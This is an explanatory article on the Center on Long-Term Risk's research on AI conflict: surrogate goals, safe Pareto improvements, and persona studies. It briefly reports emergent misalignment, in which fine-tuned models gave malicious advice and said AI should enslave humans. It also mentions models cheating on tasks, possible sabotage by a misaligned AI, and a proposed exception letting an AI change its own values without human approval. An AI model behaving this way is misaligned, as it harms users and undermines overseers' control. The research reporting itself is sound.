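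Some of these traits are hard to separate from useful ones. An agent that never punishes anybody is easy to exploit, and the learning tit-for-tat agents of 2020 cooperated because of the threat of punishment. Taylor therefore wanted to know whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive. A deeper problem is that nobody can stage a realistic conflict between two very powerful AIs to check whether a test predicts what they would do. Taylor was fairly uncertain that results from current models would carry over to later ones, and put more weight on the skills and concepts the team would gain. Taylor also thought it "pretty likely" that CLR would make a major pivot within a few years.

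### Could anyone know that the work helps?

Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Clifton (2025) explained in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* that he had come to believe "we are clueless about the sign" of interventions against s-risks, meaning that nobody can tell whether they will reduce or increase suffering overall. The other three members of CLR's conceptual research team had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

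The reasoning is clearer in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which Clifton wrote with Sylvester Kollin, DiGiovanni and Macé. Actions today have consequences far into the future, and any probabilities assigned to those consequences would often be arbitrary. Someone who counts all consequences may then have no grounds for ranking one option above another. The paper proposes setting aside the consequences we are clueless about, which tends to favour helping beings in the near future. Clifton took a part-time role directing grants for animal welfare, although he wasn't sure that this avoided the problem either.

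Clifton's doubts apply to any attempt to reduce s-risks, and he didn't say that the research on conflict had gone badly. The agenda had included a caveat in 2019 that a better understanding of commitment could make threats more effective. Staff discussed the risk of backfiring in 2021, and it later became the reason Clifton gave for leaving. One commenter on his announcement praised the agenda for setting the stage for years of research and thought it read even better in 2025, but this was a farewell message rather than an independent evaluation.

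Taylor and Tristan Cook, who took over, said they took these arguments seriously. They agreed that it is hard to be sure an intervention helps, because the outcomes CLR wants to prevent are unlikely, but they remained convinced that the work should continue. They responded with a programme called strategic readiness, which studies when an intervention is safe to carry out and when it might make things worse.

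### Why personas?

In February 2025 Taylor and Cook set out the new direction. CLR's *2025 Plans* assigned most of its research to one "externally legible" line of experiments on language models. CLR reasoned that many of the promising technical remedies for s-risks depend on AI companies, government institutes and the wider AI safety community, so it wanted to build a reputation and working relationships with them.

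Of the three candidates, CLR chose the study of model personas. A persona is a set of correlated character traits that a language model displays across many situations. The other two candidates were getting AI assistants to help with strategic research and studying how models behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations. The work on long interactions was the closest of the three to the 2019 agenda.

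CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives two reasons for studying personas. The first is that nobody has access to the future systems CLR worries about, and no single path to catastrophe stands out, so CLR wanted research that would be useful in many scenarios. The second is that personas might explain how models generalise. If certain traits go together in the text a model learns from, training it to show one of them may bring out the others. Developers could then influence behaviour in situations they can't train on directly. CLR adds that this account probably fits training to follow instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That is a serious limitation, because AI companies rely heavily on this kind of reinforcement learning.

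The best-known evidence for this kind of spillover is emergent misalignment, which CLR researchers helped to discover in 2025. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans, though the training data had nothing to do with either. CLR's *Research* page lists versions at the ICML conference and in *Nature*, and the work reached a far larger audience than any of CLR's papers on bargaining had.

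The persona agenda differs from Taylor's in two ways. CLR now puts steering traits ahead of measuring them, and it gives more weight to sadism because it also considers AIs that might create suffering without being in a conflict. CLR marks the Measurement Research Agenda as superseded, though in *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) described the new work as building on it. The same update announced that Taylor was leaving after six months as interim research director, largely because of ethical differences with CLR, which gives particular weight to preventing suffering.

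### The two agendas since 2025

By December 2025, when Cook published the annual review, CLR had settled on personas for its experiments and SPIs for its conceptual work. Both still reflected its original interest in conflict. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes unpublished experiments on whether reinforcement learning in constant-sum games makes models spiteful. In these games the payoffs always add up to the same total, so an agent can gain only what its opponent loses. A model that learned to value the opponent's loss for its own sake would have a preference that ruins bargaining. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which CLR had helped create, paid for part of this research.

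CLR's most visible practical result that year was inoculation prompting, a way to stop a model from picking up a bad trait along with a good one. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad trait, then remove it afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. CLR reported that Anthropic had found the method effective against the misalignment that follows when models learn to cheat on their tasks. CLR had lacked this kind of uptake at an AI company in 2021, but the method was a general safety technique rather than a way to prevent conflict.

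For 2026, CLR wanted to hire one to three more empirical researchers and turn its ideas on SPIs into practical requests to AI companies. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* reports five publications on personas in half a year and a decision to focus on malevolent ones. One researcher had joined the empirical team in June, but another had been on sabbatical since May and might not return. Progress on SPIs was "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". The conceptual team had four members, including Clifton, when he stepped down. CLR's staff page now lists two, DiGiovanni (who leads the work on SPIs) and Paul Knott.

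CLR now lists the 2019 agenda under "Earlier research" on its research page, but says it still influences current priorities, especially the work on SPIs.

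## What became of surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements?

Surrogate goals took up one subsection of the 2019 agenda. Clifton credited the idea there to Tobias Baumann, who proposed it in 2017. It is the agenda's only proposal that grew into its own research programme.

Clifton illustrated it with a threatener who demands resources from a target. The threatener can commit to carrying out a threat if the target refuses, and the target can commit to giving in or refusing. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the target's true interests.

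| | Threaten true goal | Threaten surrogate goal | Don't threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle column, this is the equilibrium selection problem again. The threatener may expect the target to give in while the target is determined to refuse. The threatener then carries out the threat, and both lose.

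The middle column appears when the target, or an AI that represents it, adopts a surrogate goal that is worthless to the target, such as preventing anyone from ever painting a certain rock blue. The representative treats a blue rock as a loss of 10, but the target actually loses nothing. Suppose the target gives in with probability *p*. Threatening the true goal earns the threatener 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, and threatening the surrogate earns 5*p* − 1.9(1 − *p*), which is 0.1(1 − *p*) more. The threatener therefore gains by switching to the surrogate unless the target always gives in, in which case both threats earn the same. If the target gives in half the time, the threatener's average rises from 1.5 to 1.55, and the target's rises from −7.5 to −2.5.

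This works only if the representative gives in to surrogate threats about as often as the target would have given in to real ones. If it gave in to only 40% of them, the threatener would gain 0.86 on average and would go back to threatening the true goal, which yields 1.5. Giving in too often is also a mistake. A target that gives in to real threats only 20% of the time is safe, because the threatener would lose 0.6 on average by threatening it. If its representative gave in to 30% of surrogate threats, the threatener would gain 0.17 on average and start making them. The discount of 0.1 leaves a little room for error, but it also makes threats slightly more attractive. They now benefit the threatener if the target gives in more than 27.5% of the time, down from 28.6%.

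An agent may be able to get this effect without changing its values. As DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the agent could commit to answering a surrogate threat as it would an equally credible threat against its original goal. A larger discount could compensate a threatener who isn't sure the commitment will hold.

Credibility was one of the problems Clifton had listed in 2019. Outsiders can't easily identify the goals of a system produced by machine learning, so it would have to show its surrogate goal through its behaviour, perhaps by sacrificing some of its real goal. He also worried that an agent might adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first, and so on. Each has to be a more attractive target than the one before, so the agent could end up giving away far more than it would with a single surrogate.

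### From one threat to any game

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. In their setting, people have delegates, such as AI systems, play a game for them, without knowing how the delegates will play or even how likely each way of playing is. The people can change the delegates' instructions, and the new instructions count as a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if everyone is certain to do at least as well as under the old ones.

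To prove such a thing without predicting how the delegates will play, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other delegates do. They also assume that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the labels differ.

Chicken shows why the same structure matters. Suppose the drivers can pad their cars so that each loses 2 instead of 10 in a crash. If the delegates know this and randomise as in the mixed equilibrium, each drives on half the time instead of a tenth, and each driver's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.5. But if the drivers tell their delegates to treat a padded crash as a loss of 10, the delegates face the same game as before and still crash in 1% of games. Because each driver now loses only 2 in a crash, the average payoff rises to −0.02. Neither driver can end up worse off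 than in the original game, however the delegates would have played it.

Surrogate goals work the same way, as does the simulated war if the parties turn to it only after bargaining has failed. DiGiovanni sees two advantages over older remedies. First, the parties don't need a shared idea of a fair split, the lack of which caused the agents to fail in the experiments on normative disagreement. Second, since neither party changes its demands, an SPI shouldn't make conflict more likely or either party easier to exploit.

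Oesterheld later identified a gap in the justification. Both drivers prefer the padded game to the original, but one of them might like a third set of instructions even better, such as padding the car and never swerving.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, tried to close this gap by looking for an SPI that improves on any strategies the players might have chosen. They studied program games in which each player has beliefs about what the other will submit. These beliefs may be wrong, so the players can clash. In the paper's example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners:

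| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots, so no meeting | 0 | 0 |

If each player is confident that the other will yield, both submit programs that insist on their own favourite slot, and nobody meets. A renegotiation program is meant to catch this:

1. It contains a default program, which is whatever the player would have submitted anyway.
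2. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, it plays the default.
3. If the other does, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
4. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they play the improvement. Otherwise they keep to their defaults.

Both might propose Slot 3 here, which would give each player 1 instead of 0. But one could propose Slot 1 and the other Slot 2, and then they would still disagree. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap.

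They proved that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to refuse sets that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is what they get from their least preferred efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if nobody can improve on it without hurting somebody. In the meeting game, the efficient outcomes are Slots 1 and 2 and lotteries between them, so each player's minimum is 1, which is what they would get by conceding completely.

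After a clash, player 1 accepts every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed, so the only outcome both accept gives each player 1. This offer carries little risk for player 1, because player 2 gains no more from it than from agreeing to Slot 1. If player 1 also accepted an even split worth 2 to each, a player 2 who would otherwise have agreed to Slot 1 would have a reason to hold out for the split. Each player can also make their set of accepted outcomes depend on the other's, so that they don't add the fallback where it would displace something better.

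Each player must be certain that an opponent that doesn't renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program just as it would treat that program's default. Each must also be certain that an opponent that does renegotiate won't respond to the extra outcomes by withdrawing others it would have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because the extra outcomes give an opponent no reason to retaliate, but they assume it rather than derive it. They also assume that players know each other's payoffs and choose the more accommodating of two equally good programs.

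The guarantee is modest, and they proved that in bargaining problems it can't be raised. Repeated renegotiation doesn't help, even if every round must bring a strict improvement. If each player expects the other to give way almost completely in the last round, each makes tiny offers and waits, and both can still finish arbitrarily close to the minimum, however many rounds there are. In the meeting game they would get little more than 1 each, whereas tossing a coin between Slots 1 and 2 would give them 2 each on average. In Chicken the minimum is −1, which is much better than crashing but worse than both swerving.

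An SPI can also leave much conflict in place. In an example from DiGiovanni's research agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands half the say, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, they keep their incompatible demands but agree to fight for control without the device.

All of this depends on programs that can read and verify each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied SPIs based on promises that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. In one arrangement, the players first play a token game, in which they only announce moves, having committed to act in the real game according to the result. For example, two armies might each announce "attack" or "withdraw", having promised to fight only a limited battle if both announce "attack".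 In another, the players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, and their promises depend on that.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also asked how hard it is to determine whether a game has an SPI of a given kind. They found efficient methods for some cases and proved that others are NP-hard, so the computing time probably grows extremely fast as the game gets larger. They assume that players keep their commitments. In practice, a promise that others can check only afterwards needs a penalty that still matters to whoever breaks it. After a war between AI systems, there may be nobody left to impose one.

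### If conflict is cheaper, why not demand more?

The calculation for the threat game holds the target's willingness to concede fixed and then adds a surrogate goal. A real agent would know about its surrogate goal when deciding how to bargain. Vojtěch Kovařík's main objection in *Formalizing Objections Against Surrogate Goals* was to this kind of unrealistic framing. An agent that expects an SPI to soften any conflict has less reason to be careful about its demands, and its counterparts may foresee this and refuse to take part in the SPI.

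DiGiovanni replies that agents can make their participation conditional on the other side not raising its demands, and distinguishes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if its counterpart had stayed out of the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. An agent might demand 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, which satisfies participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out, the prospect of an SPI has raised its demand, which violates foreknowledge independence.

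In the 2024 model, the players choose their programs independently, so participation independence holds automatically and, with the assumptions about beliefs, is enough. DiGiovanni finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before or after it sets its demands. An agent that sets its demands first can be reckless, because it expects threats to fall on a surrogate it doesn't yet care about, whereas an agent that already has the surrogate goal has something to lose if an opponent carries out a threat.

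The 2024 algorithm also has a problem, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out. The algorithm offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but this makes one of them, that opponents won't retaliate, less plausible. DiGiovanni thought a more conditional offer would fix the problem but had not yet confirmed this formally.

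Another objection is that if SPIs are so good for everyone, advanced AIs will adopt them without CLR's help. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably will, but worries that an early AI, or the people overseeing it, might make this impossible by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible precaution. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to ask anyone. DiGiovanni shows that such accidents are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so the case for working to prevent them rests on the enormous stakes.

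### The 2026 agenda

In February 2026 CLR held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make SPIs more likely. According to CLR, the outside participants stressed the need to clear up conceptual confusion and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. Both became part of the SPI research agenda that DiGiovanni published in April, which has three workstreams.

The first is to evaluate language models. DiGiovanni wants to test whether they endorse irreversible commitments that would rule out an SPI, including when a user asks for one, and whether they fail to suggest an SPI where it is clearly advisable. Other tests would check whether models understand the definition, reason correctly about other parties' incentives, and look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The tests would start with ordinary chats, move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to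 subagents, and then use more realistic simulations. Researchers would also test whether giving a model reading material on SPIs improves its behaviour.

By the summer, CLR had posted a brief report on its first tests, which concerned models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) set out a workflow for the early stages and a rough standard for what counts as unambiguously bad, and invited collaborators. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well results from current models will carry over to later ones. The tests may therefore be more useful for persuading AI companies that the problem is real than for measuring its size.

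The conceptual workstream covers when an agent would individually choose an SPI, and how early decisions could remove the incentive or ability to do so. One open question is what happens if an agent can commit first and influence the others. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument of the 2024 paper still holds in that case, but this work needs checking. CLR also hopes to produce a checklist of risk factors and a pitch to technical staff at AI companies. In the pitch, CLR would ask only for measures that take little effort and keep the option of using SPIs open. It would also include historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

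The last workstream prepares for AI systems to take over some of the research. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of context. CLR is building a benchmark to track which tasks models can handle, but plans to keep it private for now because companies could use it to train models in conceptual reasoning more generally. Deliberate sabotage by a misaligned AI worries DiGiovanni less here than it might in other research, since an SPI is supposed to benefit the misaligned AI too.

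Despite a shortage of staff, CLR made some progress on all three workstreams in the first half of 2026. Only one of its eight summer fellows worked on SPIs, with Sauerberg as an outside mentor, while six worked on model personas. CLR therefore turned to recruitment and announced a four-week online course for August. The course would take five to seven hours a week, with an optional paid project afterwards. CLR planned to hire for SPI research, so the course was also a way to try out candidates.

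DiGiovanni's *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* appeared on 20 November 2026. CLR still wants the AIs it can influence to use SPIs, and the agents they bargain with to be willing to take part. DiGiovanni expects those AIs to be better placed than people to implement SPIs, partly because they will be better at making commitments. In the meantime, CLR's task is to keep people and early AIs from ruling out SPIs or destroying others' incentives to agree to them. DiGiovanni thinks both dangers are greater if the leading AI companies pay little attention to SPIs and their models aren't especially good at reasoning about them.
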